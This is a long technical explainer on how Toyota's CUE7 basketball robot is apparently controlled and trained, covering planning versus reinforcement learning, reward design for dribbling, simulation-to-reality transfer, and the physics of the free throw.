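J(w) = E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ)], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

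The reward at step t is r(xₜ, uₜ), and E is the average over many runs, which differ by chance. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, with 100 decisions a second and a γ of 0.99, a reward one second away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

During training, the program tries commands, records the rewards and shifts w a little in a direction that should increase J. One way to calculate that direction, the policy gradient, is proportional to:

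E[Q(x, u) ∇ log π(u | x)]

Q(x, u) is the expected discounted reward if the robot carries out command u in state x and follows the policy afterwards. The second factor, ∇ log π(u | x), is the direction in which to change w to make that command more likely. Multiplying the two favors the commands with the best results and makes the others less likely. Jeon and colleagues used a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which also keeps each update small so that one bad batch of experience does not ruin the policy. Toyota has not named its algorithm.

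The two methods place different demands on the engineers and on the robot's computer:

| | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers supply | A model, costs and limits | A simulator, rewards and training conditions |
| Calculation in advance | Little | Hours or more of simulated practice |
| Calculation while moving | A new optimization at every step | One quick pass through the policy |
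| Limits on speed or tilt | Written into the problem | Usually encouraged through penalties |
| A new goal | Change the costs | Retrain, unless training covered it |

### One move across the court

According to Seisanzai Japan, the only published source on how CUE7 divides the work, planning handles the basic paths and learning handles complex operations such as balance. The article offers this as an example, so the full division may be more complicated. CUE7's move from centre court to the free-throw line illustrates how this split could work, but the speeds, limits and signals in this reconstruction are assumptions.

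The planner starts with the robot's position and its target. Because the policy handles balance, the planner can use a simple model that treats the robot as a point that speeds up, slows down and turns. The planner might limit sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², which corresponds to a lean of about 17 degrees and caps the speed at about 2.4 m/s on a curve of 2 m radius. The solver finds a path within the limits, and the planner passes the first part of it to the policy as a target speed and turning rate.

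The policy combines those targets with readings of the robot's tilt and joint angles, and outputs commands for the wheels and legs. To set off, it rolls the wheels slightly backward so that the body leans forward. In the curve, it bends the inner leg to lean the robot inward. A policy trained to follow a target speed, like the one on Toyota's walking test robot, could take that target from a planner. There may also be a third layer. According to *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control and Gait Control* (2025), the policy in a legged robot usually outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller calculates the motor torque.

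Suppose a wheel slips in the curve and the robot ends up 10 cm outside its path. The policy responds to the change in tilt by driving the wheels back under the body. At its next update, the planner calculates a new path from the robot's actual position to the free-throw line, perhaps with a tighter turn or a lower speed.

The planner also has to start braking early enough. Stopping from 2 m/s at a steady 1 m/s² takes two seconds and 2 m. A plan that covered only one second would end before the robot could stop, so it would need either a good estimate V of what happens after the plan ends or a rule that limits speed near the target. When the robot reaches the line, the target speed drops to zero, but the policy still has to move the wheels to keep the robot upright while it dribbles.

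### Why this is not scripted motion

Model predictive control would correct the error from the slip in the curve because each new plan starts from where the robot is. If it were the step-by-step programming that Fox News described, the robot would repeat stored commands regardless of the slip and finish about 10 cm from the free-throw line, or further away if the slip had also turned it.

The description fits CUE6's record throw better, because each joint followed a path set before the throw began.

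Model predictive control needs a lot of work from engineers, as Fox News says. They write the model, objective and limits, and they would have to extend the model before the robot could plan something new, such as pushing a ball. Reinforcement learning also needs engineers, to build the simulator and choose the rewards. In the usual arrangement, training ends before the robot performs and the learned policy then stays fixed, while the planner solves a new problem at every step during the show. Fox News compares CUE7 to a player who reads the game in real time instead of memorizing every play, which in that arrangement describes the planner better than the policy.

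### Hybrids on other robots

Other teams have combined learning and planning in several ways. Jeon and colleagues describe an earlier controller, by Jenelten and colleagues, that resembles the one Seisanzai Japan reports for CUE7. Its policy learned to follow the body states and foot movements that a planner predicted. The planner also had to run during training, on large clusters of processors, and training took weeks even with only two or three plans a second.

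Jeon and colleagues ran the planner and the policy side by side and added their motor torques:

τ = τ(planner) + λ τ(policy)

The factor λ sets the weight given to the policy's output, and the researchers used 0.1 when comparing designs. Their robot, the MIT Humanoid, is a two-legged walker weighing about 25 kg. In simulation, the hybrid could follow a range of forward speeds about 78 per cent wider than the planner alone could. The range was 12 per cent wider for sideways speeds and 9 per cent wider for turning. With the planner alone, the robot's knees collided in fast turns, and it soon fell on uneven ground because the planner assumed a flat floor. The hybrid avoided the collisions by raising the body, and it crossed uneven ground without having trained on any.

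A policy trained without the planner covered a similar range of speeds, so learning alone could have produced the speed gain. Adding the planner mainly improved the way the robot moved. Without the planner, the policy vibrated the robot's ankles so that it glided across the floor, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to flaws in the simulated physics. The hybrid, trained with the same rewards, took clear steps. Training it took three to four hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the same number of updates without the planner. The real robot walked forwards and sideways and turned, but the team limited these tests to avoid breaking it.

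*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy above the planner, the reverse of the split described for CUE7. The paper's largest robot, Centauro, has four wheeled legs and weighs 120 kg, about as much as CUE6. Four times a second, the policy sets how the body should move and when to lift each foot. The planner then works out the motion 20 times a second. It doesn't have to choose the stepping sequence, which is difficult because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every foot and every step.

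Training took 4 to 10 million steps, roughly a tenth of what learning alone typically needs. The hybrid then worked on the real Centauro without further training, even though it was trained without domain randomization, the common precaution of varying friction, sensor noise and other conditions in the simulation. In simulation, Centauro used about a third as much energy per unit of weight and distance when it could roll as when it could only walk, but this shows the benefit of wheels more than of the hybrid.

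The method also failed in some cases, with some simulated walking robots learning to stand still when the policy updated at an unsuitable rate. Patrizi and colleagues have not yet systematically tested how the hybrid copes with strong, lasting disturbances. On the real Centauro, the planner started each plan from its own previous prediction instead of the measured state, although the policy still received sensor readings. A robot on four wheels can tolerate that, but CUE7 must correct errors in its tilt. In the pendulum example, once a fall is under way, the tilt would nearly double in the quarter of a second between Centauro's policy updates.

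CUE7's balance therefore requires a fast controller, which may be one reason Toyota used a learned policy for it. Centauro's onboard computer took only a third of a millisecond to run its policy once. But planners can also be fast. The MIT Humanoid's planner could run 200 to 300 times a second on a single processor thread.

Evidence from real robots remains limited. *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025), which applies a hybrid to two-legged walking, leaves extensive hardware experiments to future work. Neither the MIT Humanoid nor Centauro balances on two wheels or handles a ball, so their results are weak evidence of how much CUE7 gains from its hybrid.

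### How much risk the planner removes

According to Seisanzai Japan, Toyota paired the two methods because reinforcement learning can lead to unstable movements and unexpected behaviour. The gliding humanoid is one example of this, and Toyota's researchers had similar problems with their walking robot. Some of its gaits looked stable in simulation but relied on oscillating commands, shuffling feet or abrupt leg movements that the real robot could not easily reproduce.

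A planner removes part of the risk by choosing the route, so the policy does not have to determine where a 74 kg robot goes in an arena full of people. The planner can also keep speeds and turns within the range covered in training. This helps because, as Reiter and colleagues note, learned policies tend to perform poorly outside their training conditions.

Seisanzai Japan goes further and says the hybrid enables both safety and high performance. That claim is too strong if the article describes the division of labour correctly, because the learned policy still controls the balance. If the policy drives the wheels the wrong way, the planner can only change the next target speed or path. The planner's constraints apply to the planned motion, so they do not block a bad motor command. Even with 20 plans a second, a fall in the pendulum example would grow by about 14 per cent between plans, and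 a new path would not help if the policy kept responding wrongly.

The planner can fail too, since its guarantees hold only as far as its model is accurate. If the robot has already tipped beyond the maximum tilt, there may be no plan that meets every condition, and the solver then returns nothing. Engineers often replace strict limits with heavy penalties so that the solver can still return the least bad plan. Jeon and colleagues chose their way of adding torques partly to keep the policy's output reasonable if the planner's solution went wrong. In their tests on uneven ground, the policy compensated for the planner's mistakes.

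Combining learning and planning reduces the risk from odd choices of route and speed, but much of the risk of a fall remains. Protecting people nearby would depend more on other measures, such as keeping them at a distance, limiting motor torque or having the robot sit down safely when something fails. Toyota has not said which of these measures CUE7 uses.

### What Toyota has not published

Toyota Times reports that the team calls CUE7 a "full model change", but neither its written summary nor the announcement from リョーサン菱洋 about the robot's computer describes the controller. Toyota has not published the planner's model, cost function or limits, how far ahead it plans, or how often it updates. The policy's inputs and outputs are also unknown, as is whether one policy handles both balance and dribbling.

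Seisanzai Japan does not say which method moves the arms during a free throw. The method affects how the robot can handle the recoil. A planner that controlled both the arms and the wheels could lean the robot forward before the push came. A separate balance policy could do the same only if it received information about the throw in advance, such as the planned arm movements. Otherwise, it would have to correct the tilt after the push had begun.

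## How a robot is trained to dribble

Toyota has said more about how it teaches a robot to dribble than about the rest of CUE7's software. The details come from an interview Toyota published with Takahiro Ito and Mitsuki Morita, who study motion control at its Frontier Research Center. They taught a legged humanoid test platform, not CUE7, to walk as well as to dribble.

### Learning to walk

For walking, Ito and Morita could draw on a lot of earlier research, and they wrote the rewards by hand. One was the bonus for moving at close to a target speed. Researchers often write such a bonus as exp(−δ(v − v*)²), where v is the actual speed, v* is the target and δ sets how sharply the bonus falls as the two move apart. With a δ of 4 and a target of 1 m/s, a robot gets 1 point per step at the target speed and 0.37 at half that speed. Getting slightly closer to the target therefore always raises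 the reward, even before the robot can walk properly.

Running thousands of copies at once let the simulated robots learn to balance and walk within one to two hours of training. Every copy uses the same policy but tries slightly different movements, so the copies fall at different times and for different reasons. The training procedure pools their results before each change to the policy. If 4,000 copies each practised for one simulated hour, together they would collect more than five months of walking.

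The researchers trained forward, backward and turning motions before moving to the real robot. It did not walk stably at first, so they refined its behaviour over repeated tests. The finished version could recover its balance when something disturbed it.

### Why a ball is harder

A dribbling robot has to control a ball it touches only briefly. Ito said that a walking robot can largely choose when to put its foot down, whereas a dribbling robot has to meet the ball at the right moment. A ball stays within 10 cm of the top of its bounce for just under 0.3 seconds, so the hand has little time to reach it before it falls.

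The hand also has to put energy back into the ball. A ball that leaves the floor at 80 per cent of its landing speed rises to only 64 per cent of the height it fell from, so without a push it would soon bounce too low for the hand to reach. The push has to be straight as well as strong enough. With about 0.7 seconds between touches, a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s carries the ball 14 cm from where the hand last touched it, and the next push has to correct for that.

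Morita said that a reward for dribbling had to account for the speed and direction of the ball as it left the hand, and whether the robot kept control of it. The team found these hard to express as numbers, and the rewards they wrote by hand tended to produce unnatural movements. This problem is common because a reward affects only what it measures. If it measures the ball's speed and direction but not the arm's movement, the robot can score well by slapping at the ball with a stiff elbow. The engineers can add a penalty for that, but then they have to balance it against the rest of the reward and train again. Morita called this constant tuning time-consuming.

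### Copying a human player

The researchers used motion capture, which tracks the movement of the body, to record people dribbling. They converted the recorded joint angles and speeds to fit the robot's skeleton and the range of its joints. The robot earned more reward the more closely it matched the resulting reference motion.

Toyota does not explain in detail how it converts a person's movements into the robot's. In *HumanX*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) taught basketball moves to the Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid. To convert the movements, they matched key points on the person to points on the robot, scaled the skeleton to the robot's size and searched for joint angles that put the robot's key points in the right places.

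Scaling a player's recorded movements to a robot's size is harder for a dribble than for a wave of the hand, because gravity stays the same. If a robot as tall as CUE7 copied a player 1.8 m tall and dribbled from a proportionally greater height, each bounce would take about 10 per cent longer, since the time a ball takes to fall grows with the square root of the height. The robot would have to slow the recorded rhythm, push the ball harder or dribble from a lower height.

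Reinforcement learning has to find motor commands that keep the robot close to the recorded reference motion while it stays upright and controls the ball. The robot can't just replay this motion, because the recording gives the joint angles over time but not the motor commands that will produce them, and the real ball will not return to exactly the same place each time.

Toyota has not published its reward formula. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SkillMimic*, used a typical one to train simulated basketball players. In simplified form, the reward at each moment is:

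r = exp(−λ₁e(body)) × exp(−λ₂e(ball)) × exp(−λ₃e(relative)) × exp(−λ₄e(contact))

Each e is an error, and each λ sets how heavily that error counts:

- e(body) measures how far the robot's joint positions, angles and speeds are from the reference.
- e(ball) does the same for the ball.
- e(relative) compares the ball's position relative to the hands and other parts of the body.
- e(contact) counts wrong contacts, such as a hand that should be touching the ball but isn't.

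A perfect match gives a reward of 1. If e(ball) is the squared distance in metres and λ₂ is 20, a ball 10 cm out of place multiplies the reward by 0.82, and a ball 30 cm out of place by 0.17. The full reward also has a factor that discourages jitter.

Because the factors are multiplied, the robot can't earn a high reward by doing well on only some of them. If the reward were their average, a robot that moved its arms perfectly while the ball rolled away would still earn most of the reward. Zhao and colleagues tested this on recordings of eight basketball moves. Without multiplication, the simulated player's joints were on average 4 cm from the reference, slightly closer than with the full reward, but the ball was 1.7 m from where it should have been. With the full reward, the ball's average error was 8 cm.

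The contact factor mattered almost as much. Without it, the simulated players kept the ball near its reference path in other ways, such as steadying it with the head or a wrist. The share of moments in which body, ball and contacts were all correct fell from 82 per cent to 14 per cent. Ito and Morita also accounted for contact by extracting the times when the person touched the ball, so that the robot learned to touch it at suitable moments. Ito said the resulting dribble looked natural and worked repeatedly on the real robot.

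Researchers disagree about the best way to combine the reward terms. *SkillMimic* multiplies them, but Wang and colleagues, several of whom worked on it, found that the multiplied reward was difficult to balance with the extra terms that keep a robot's movements smooth. In a simulated test of catching a pass and shooting, *SkillMimic* never succeeded. The basic version of Wang and colleagues' method succeeded 93 per cent of the time when the pass matched the original recording. This version concentrates on the lines between the ball and points on the body, so that the hand learns to follow the ball when it is slightly out of place.

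### Making the simulation more like the robot

A good reward does not help if the simulated robot behaves differently from the real one. Ito and Morita describe two ways to reduce this difference for walking.

One was domain randomization. They varied the friction of the simulated floor and added noise to the readings from the joint encoders and the inertial measurement unit. If ξ stands for the conditions in one simulated run, training then looks for the policy settings w with the highest average result:

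maximise E[J(w, ξ)], averaged over the range of ξ

Floor friction shows why varying the conditions in training helps. A foot can push sideways with at most μ times the force pressing it down, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A policy trained only at a μ of 0.8 may learn to push almost to that limit, and the robot will then slip on a floor where μ is 0.6. If training covers values from 0.5 to 1, pushing that hard often makes the robot fall, so the policy learns to push more gently.

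The range can also be too wide. *DribbleBot* (2023), a study of a four-legged robot that dribbles a ball with its feet, varied the ball's mass and the drag of the ground but made few changes to the terrain or gravity while training the dribble. Many combinations of terrain and gravity made dribbling impossible, so the robot could have learned nothing useful from them.

Ito and Morita also corrected the simulator itself, which Toyota calls "Real2Sim". They sent commands to the real motors, recorded how the joints moved and adjusted the simulated motors until they moved the same way. A simple model of a moving joint is:

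I q″ = τ − b q′ − c sign(q′)

Here q is the joint's angle, τ is the motor's torque and I is the inertia. The term b q′ is viscous friction, which grows with speed, and c is dynamic friction, which is the same at any speed. A joint at rest also needs enough torque to overcome static friction before it moves. Toyota fitted values for the inertia and all three kinds of friction.

The team used black-box optimization to find values for the simulation that brought its joint angles close to the measured ones. CUE6's engineers had used the same kind of search to tune that robot's movement for its longest throw.

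The two measures work well together because fitting the motors brings the simulation close to one robot on one day, while randomization covers later changes, such as a different floor or a noisier sensor.

The simulated ball needs the same care, as an appendix to *SkillMimic* shows. Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated player with a ball whose properties never changed, then tested it with altered balls. The player could still dribble forward in at least 84 per cent of trials when the ball was 10 per cent larger or smaller, and it could also handle considerable changes in bounciness. To make training faster and more stable, they had given the original ball the density of water, 1,000 kg/m³. A solid ball of that density and size weighs 7.2 kg, about twelve times as much as a real basketball. When they cut the density to a tenth, which is still slightly too heavy, the player succeeded in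 only 0.1 per cent of trials. A robot that learned to dribble with the original ball would probably fail with a real one.

### Seeing the ball too late

Morita said the biggest difficulty in moving the dribble to the real robot was perceiving the ball. A simulator can give the policy the ball's exact position and speed. The test platform had to estimate them from a camera in its head. The estimates were slightly wrong and arrived late, so behaviour that worked in simulation often failed.

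Even a short delay matters. A ball pushed down from waist height can be moving at 5 m/s just above the floor. If the estimate of its position is 50 milliseconds old, the ball has moved on by:

5 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.25 m

A basketball is about 24 cm across, so the robot would misjudge the ball's position by a full ball's width. The error shrinks as the ball rises and slows. At 1 m/s it is only 5 cm, but the hand has to start moving before then.

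If the delay is known, a program can correct for it by adding the distance the ball should have travelled in that time. This works badly around a bounce. Suppose the camera records the underside of the ball 12.5 cm above the floor, falling at 5 m/s. Fifty milliseconds later, a simple forecast puts it 12.5 cm below the floor, but the ball has bounced and is about 10 cm above the floor. The program has to account for the floor and how well the ball bounces. The delay also has to be steady, because a variation of 10 milliseconds adds another 5 cm of uncertainty at this speed.

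Speed is harder to estimate than position. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and each position is wrong by about 1 cm, the speed calculated from two successive pictures will typically be wrong by about 0.4 m/s. Averaging over more pictures reduces this error but uses older information, which adds to the delay.

Ito and Morita's answer was to make the simulated robot's view of the ball equally poor. They used motion capture to measure the errors and delay of the real camera system, and then built these into the simulator. In a simple version, the policy no longer receives the ball's true position p(t), but:

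o(t) = p(t − d) + ε

where d is the delay and ε is a random error. The policy still earns its reward according to where the ball really is, so it has to learn movements that allow for both. According to Morita, this made dribbling on the real robot successful. Toyota does not give the size of the delay or the errors, or say how many times in a row the robot could bounce the ball.

Other teams have used similar methods. *DribbleBot* varied the camera's average delay between 20 and 60 milliseconds from one simulated run to the next. Wang and colleagues tracked the ball with motion capture in some of their experiments, and the signal sometimes dropped out when something blocked the view. The robot could collapse during these gaps unless they had simulated them in training. Toyota's approach, unlike *DribbleBot*'s, starts from measurements of its own camera. That should make the simulation more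 accurate, as long as the camera works as well in an arena as it did where the team measured it.

Better tracking would not close the whole gap between simulation and the real robot. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) reports tests of a Unitree G1 that dribbled a football with its feet, using external motion capture rather than a camera on the robot to track the ball. The error in the ball's speed still rose from about 9 per cent in simulation to 30 per cent on the real robot, and the response time nearly doubled, to 2.4 seconds. The real ball left the foot faster than the simulated one, which was rigid. A real ball squashes on impact, which changes how long the contact lasts and how much speed the ball gains. A basketball also squashes against the floor and the palm, so the same error could affect dribbling by hand, although Ito and Morita do not mention it.

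### From the test platform to CUE7

The interview is undated and does not name CUE7. Ito said the team was working to bring the dribble from the test platform to CUE, and that the first step was to transfer the new learning framework and refine it until the robot performed reliably.

The engineers probably had to train the policy again for CUE7, because a policy sends commands to particular joints and CUE7 has different arms and motors from the test platform. They could keep the human recordings and the training method, but they would have to convert the motion to CUE7's body, adjust the simulated motors to match its real ones, and measure its camera's errors again.

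CUE7's wheels make it harder to balance while dribbling. Each time the robot pushes the ball down, the ball pushes its hand up. If the ball reached the hand at 1 m/s and left at 3 m/s, half a metre in front of the wheels, the simplified robot from the recoil example would start tipping backward at about 0.6 degrees per second. That is a fifth of the effect of a free throw, but it happens with every bounce. CUE7 has to drive its wheels to counter the push, which is small enough for a robot standing on feet to resist without moving them.

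Little public information is available about CUE7's training. According to Toyota Times, the team taught it to move around the court and dribble with smooth, human-like movements. Its controller includes reinforcement learning, and it has a camera in its head, like the test platform. CUE6, by contrast, had foot-mounted cameras to help it track the ball, according to Ticong. The available details about CUE7 fit the method that Ito and Morita describe. A reporter at the debut also noticed its human-like wrist action, which training with a human reference motion should produce. CUE7 very likely learned to dribble this way, but Toyota has not confirmed it or said how closely the final training matched the earlier experiments.

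### Basketball skills on other humanoids

Several research groups have taught humanoids basketball, mostly in simulation, from recordings of people. *SkillMimic* trained one policy to perform several moves, including dribbling, layups and shots. Zhao and colleagues then trained a second program to choose among these moves so that the simulated player could dribble towards the basket, shoot and collect the rebound. It succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials, while standard reinforcement learning without recorded skills never succeeded.

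These early policies depended heavily on their recordings. In *SkillMimic-V2*, Yu, Tsui and colleagues (2025) gave the method only one clip of one to three seconds for each of five skills. It managed most dribbles but almost no shots or layups, and its average success rate was 53 per cent. The researchers then started many practice runs slightly off the recorded path, or in the middle of a different skill, so that the policy learned to return to it. They also gave the policy a short memory of recent movements. Average success rose to 97 per cent, and success in switching between skills rose from 15 to 94 per cent. Training all five skills together took about 24 hours on one graphics card and covered roughly 250 days of simulated play.

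The improved policy succeeded only 49 per cent of the time when the researchers started it from random positions near the recorded ones. This test is harder than starting exactly on the recorded path and closer to what a robot faces when a ball bounces oddly.

A player who wants to shoot after dribbling must first bring the ball under control. Recordings of dribbles and shots do not show how to connect them, and this step is hard to reward because its only purpose is to make the shot possible. In *Learning to Ball*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) solved this by first training policies for dribbling and shooting, then a third policy to gather the ball. The third policy started from situations that arise during a dribble and earned more reward for reaching positions from which the shooting policy was predicted to do well, while the shooting policy adapted to these new starting positions. The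 simulated player made 91.8 per cent of its shots off the dribble, including some that began with its back to the hoop. The team needed no recordings of the ball's path because it rewarded the policies for completing each task instead.

Real robots have attempted some of the same moves. Pandaily's *Unitree G1 Nails a Perfect Layup* (November 2025) describes a video from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology of the 1.3 m tall robot playing basketball. Tangermann's *National Robotic Basketball Association* quotes Yinhuai Wang, a doctoral student at the university, calling it the first real-world basketball demonstration by a humanoid. But Toyota's robots had been shooting in public since 2018, and CUE5 had dribbled in 2021. The claim might hold if it were limited to legged robots that move around with the ball.

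*HumanX*, whose first author is Wang, describes how the team filmed each skill once on a phone and adapted the person's movement to the robot. They did not need to track the ball accurately in the video, because they fixed its position relative to the palms while the person held it and used a physics simulator to calculate its flight after the release. By changing the ball's speed and position, they could turn one clip into 50 different examples.

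In the simulated test of catching and shooting, the basic version succeeded in 93 per cent of trials that matched the original clip but in only 5 per cent when the pass or the target changed. Random pushes during training, the extra examples and other improvements raised success in the changed trials to 65 per cent, while success in the matching trials fell to 87 per cent. If Toyota's robot had learned from only one recorded dribble without such variation, it might have copied the movement well and still lost the ball after an uneven bounce.

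On the real G1, Wang and colleagues ran ten trials of each of five basketball skills. The robot succeeded in eight trials of dribbling, eight of jump shots, seven of layups, nine of a fake followed by a turning shot, and all ten of picking up the ball. These rates are rough because ten trials is a small sample. A robot that succeeds eight times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 45 and 97 per cent.

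The published rates for dribbling and shooting do not all measure the same thing:

| Work | Robot | Dribbling | Shooting | What counted as a successful shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated | 80% | 98% | The ball rose to within 10 cm of a target height |
| Yu and colleagues | Simulated | 98–99% | 98% | The player kept performing the skill for 10 seconds |
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated | Not given | 92% | The ball went in |
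| Wang and colleagues | Real Unitree G1 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The robot finished without dropping the ball or falling |

Only the rate from *Learning to Ball* measures shooting accuracy in the ordinary sense. The G1's eight successful jump shots were not necessarily eight baskets.

The G1 performed all five skills without seeing the ball. During training, the team used a policy with exact data on the simulated ball to train a second policy that received data only from the robot's own body. The second policy had to infer the ball's movement from its effect on the joints. This may not contradict Morita's view that accurate perception is crucial, because the G1 started each dribble with the ball in its hand and had to complete only a set sequence. A robot that cannot see the ball is unlikely to detect that the ball has drifted out of reach between touches. When the G1 had to catch and return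 passes from a person, the team used motion capture, and the robot succeeded in 41 of 50 trials.

That system needed 14 cameras around a 5 m by 5 m space, so it would not work for a robot that crosses a full court. Wang and colleagues call it costly and plan to use cameras on the robot instead, as Toyota did on its test platform. Toyota's way of tracking the ball is more practical, but the G1 team has published more evidence of how well its robot performs.

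The G1 also moves more freely with the ball than CUE7, which so far dribbles only on the spot. Robots that dribble with their feet can already go around obstacles. *Dribble Master* (2025) describes a humanoid that took a ball past three obstacles to a goal, although a person chose the ball's direction with a joystick.

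## How the free throw works

CUE7 has to get the ball's speed and direction right before it lets go, because it can't correct a shot after the release, whereas a robot that pushes the ball badly while dribbling can correct it on the next bounce.

### From finding the hoop to the follow-through

CUE7 first finds the hoop and measures the distance to it. According to Ticong, it then slightly adjusts its posture and the angle of its arms, lifts the ball into a fixed shooting position and releases it.

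In *Lethal Shooter and a robot shooter*, an article for the drinks company Red Bull, Hunter quotes Nomi on how CUE6 aimed. The robot turned on its wheels to face the hoop, so even from off to one side it only had to measure the distance. A camera in its chest located the hoop, and the program chose a body movement that would throw the ball that far.

Nomi expected aiming to become harder for a robot that walks on two legs, because it could not always face the hoop and would move up and down. CUE7 avoids part of this problem because it still has wheels and can turn on the spot by driving them in opposite directions. But its hand moves whenever it bends its knees or tilts, so it helps to start every throw from the same position.

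From there, the arms speed the ball up over a fraction of a second. An open palm can push a ball but can't pull it back, so the ball leaves once the hand slows down more sharply than gravity slows the ball. The follow-through after that has no effect on the flight.

The moment of release matters because a swinging hand keeps changing direction. If the hand travels at 7 m/s along a curve with a radius of 60 cm, its direction changes by more than 3 degrees in 5 milliseconds. A robot can reduce this change by coordinating its shoulder, elbow and wrist so that the hand moves in a straighter line near the release.

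### The speed the ball needs

Suppose the ball leaves the hand at speed v and at an angle θ above the horizontal. If the air has no effect, the ball keeps its horizontal speed, v cos θ, while gravity changes its vertical speed, which starts at v sin θ. After a time t, the ball has travelled a horizontal distance x and risen by a height h:

x = vt cos θ

h = vt sin θ − ½gt²

The first equation gives t = x / (v cos θ). Substituting this into the second gives:

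h = x tan θ − gx² / (2v² cos² θ)

Solving for the speed gives:

v² = gx² / (2 cos² θ (x tan θ − h))

The free-throw line is 4.225 m from the centre of the hoop, which is 3.05 m high. If CUE7 releases the ball 2.3 m above the floor, as in the recoil example, h is 0.75 m. At a release angle of 52 degrees, the ball must then leave at about 7.0 m/s, and it reaches the hoop in just under a second.

Air resistance raises the required speed a little. For a 24.5 m throw from the same height, the equation gives a minimum of 15.7 m/s. That is only about 4 per cent below the 16.3 m/s from Toyota's simulation for CUE6, even though the throw is almost six times as long as a free throw.

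The ball comes down at a shallower angle than it went up, because the hoop is higher than the hand. The entry angle β follows from the slope of the path at the hoop:

tan β = tan θ − 2h/x

For the 52-degree throw, β is about 43 degrees. The hoop's inner diameter is about 45.7 cm, but from that direction the hoop looks like an oval measuring only 45.7 × sin 43°, or about 31 cm, from front to back. The ball is 24 cm across, which leaves 7 cm to spare, so it can land about 5 cm short or long without touching the rim.

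The flatter the ball's path into the hoop, the smaller the opening it has to pass through. Below an entry angle of about 32 degrees, the opening is narrower than the ball, so a clean shot is impossible. In this example, a clean shot needs a release angle of at least 44 degrees. *The physics of an optimal basketball free throw* (2017) derives a formula for the minimum angle and supports its model with simulations and real free throws at a school. On a graph of speed against angle, the successful throws form a smile-shaped band that is lowest near the angle that needs the least speed.

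In a challenge described in Hunter's article, CUE6's team had to allow for a smaller, 13-inch (33 cm) hoop. A ball would have to enter that hoop at about 47 degrees or more to drop through cleanly. In this example, the robot would have to release the ball from the free-throw line at 55 degrees or more. Nomi said he had prepared shots with unusual trajectories because he had heard about the special hoop.

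### What a small error does

The landing point is very sensitive to speed. To a good approximation, a small change in speed, Δv, moves it by:

Δx = 2(x tan θ − h) / tan β × Δv/v

At 52 degrees, throwing 1 per cent (7 cm/s) too fast makes the ball land 10 cm long. That is twice the clean margin, so a clean free throw has to be within about half a per cent of the right speed. The robot also has to judge the distance well, because if its sensors put the hoop 4 cm too far away, an otherwise perfect throw will land 4 cm long.

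An error in the release angle does much less harm here:

| | Free throw, 4.225 m | Three-pointer, 6.75 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release speed at 52° | 7.0 m/s | 8.6 m/s |
| Entry angle | 43° | 47° |
| Clean margin, short or long | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| Speed 1% too high | 10 cm long | 15 cm long |
| Angle 1° too high | 2 cm short | 4 cm short |

From the three-point line, the margin for a clean shot is slightly larger than on a free throw because the ball enters the hoop more steeply, but the same percentage error in speed moves the landing point 1.5 times as far. CUE2's engineers found that sideways errors also grow with distance.

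The small effect of the angle error is a consequence of choosing 52 degrees. Raising the angle keeps the ball in the air longer but reduces its forward speed. At low angles, the longer flight matters more, so a slightly higher throw goes further. At high angles, the loss of forward speed matters more, so a slightly higher throw falls short. Between them is an angle at which the two effects cancel for small changes:

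θ = 45° + ½ arctan(h/x)

In this example, that angle is 50 degrees, which is also where the ball needs the least speed to reach the hoop. A three-pointer needs the least speed at 48 degrees, so a 52-degree release is further from that minimum and more sensitive to angle.

| Release angle | Speed needed | Entry angle | Clean margin, short or long | Angle 1° too high | Speed 1% too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
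| 45° | 7.10 m/s | 33° | 0.7 cm | 3.6 cm long | 11 cm long |
| 50° | 7.03 m/s | 40° | 4 cm | 0.4 cm short | 10 cm long |
| 52° | 7.04 m/s | 43° | 5 cm | 1.8 cm short | 10 cm long |
| 55° | 7.10 m/s | 47° | 6 cm | 4.0 cm short | 10 cm long |
| 60° | 7.30 m/s | 54° | 8 cm | 7.7 cm short | 10 cm long |

If the robot's hand moved in a curve and released the ball 5 milliseconds early, the ball would leave at an angle a little over 3 degrees too high. It would land about 9 cm short if the robot had aimed for a launch angle of 52 degrees, but about 28 cm short if it had aimed for 60.

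### Which angle is best

Peter Brancazio, a physicist at Brooklyn College, introduced the idea of a minimum-speed angle in 1981. This is the launch angle at which a shot needs the least speed to reach the basket, and it suits human players because gentler movements tend to vary less. Physics Today's *The physics of scoring in basketball* (2010) reports his view that 45 degrees is usually the wrong angle for a shot. A 45-degree shot needs the least speed only when the target is level with the hand, and the basket is normally higher.

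A steeper shot meets a larger opening, so the best launch angle may be higher than the minimum-speed angle. In *Optimal release conditions for the free throw in men's basketball*, Tran and Silverberg compared hundreds of thousands of simulated shots, varying the height, speed, launch angle, side angle and backspin. They assumed a player who makes 70 per cent of free throws and releases the ball 2.134 m (7 feet) above the floor. The best launch angle was 52 degrees, with the ball aimed towards the back of the ring.

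Scientific American's rule of thumb for players is that the ball should peak level with the top of the backboard. The 52-degree shot in the example peaks about 3.9 m above the floor, close to the top of a standard backboard at 3.95 m.

*Optimal trajectory for the basketball free throw* (1997) recommends a steeper shot, at about 60 degrees and 7.3 m/s. Its model kept the ball in the vertical plane through the middle of the hoop but allowed it to bounce off the rim and backboard. The model used the spread in a shooter's angle and speed to find the best trajectory.

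A simplified calculation shows that the shooter's errors can account for a difference this large. Suppose only clean shots count and the errors in speed and angle are random and independent. A shooter whose speed typically varies by 1 per cent and whose angle varies by 1 degree does best at about 60 degrees. Halving the speed error lowers the best angle to about 55 degrees, because a larger opening then matters less than being less sensitive to errors in angle. Halving the angle error instead raises the best angle to about 65 degrees. The two studies also treated bounces and release positions differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

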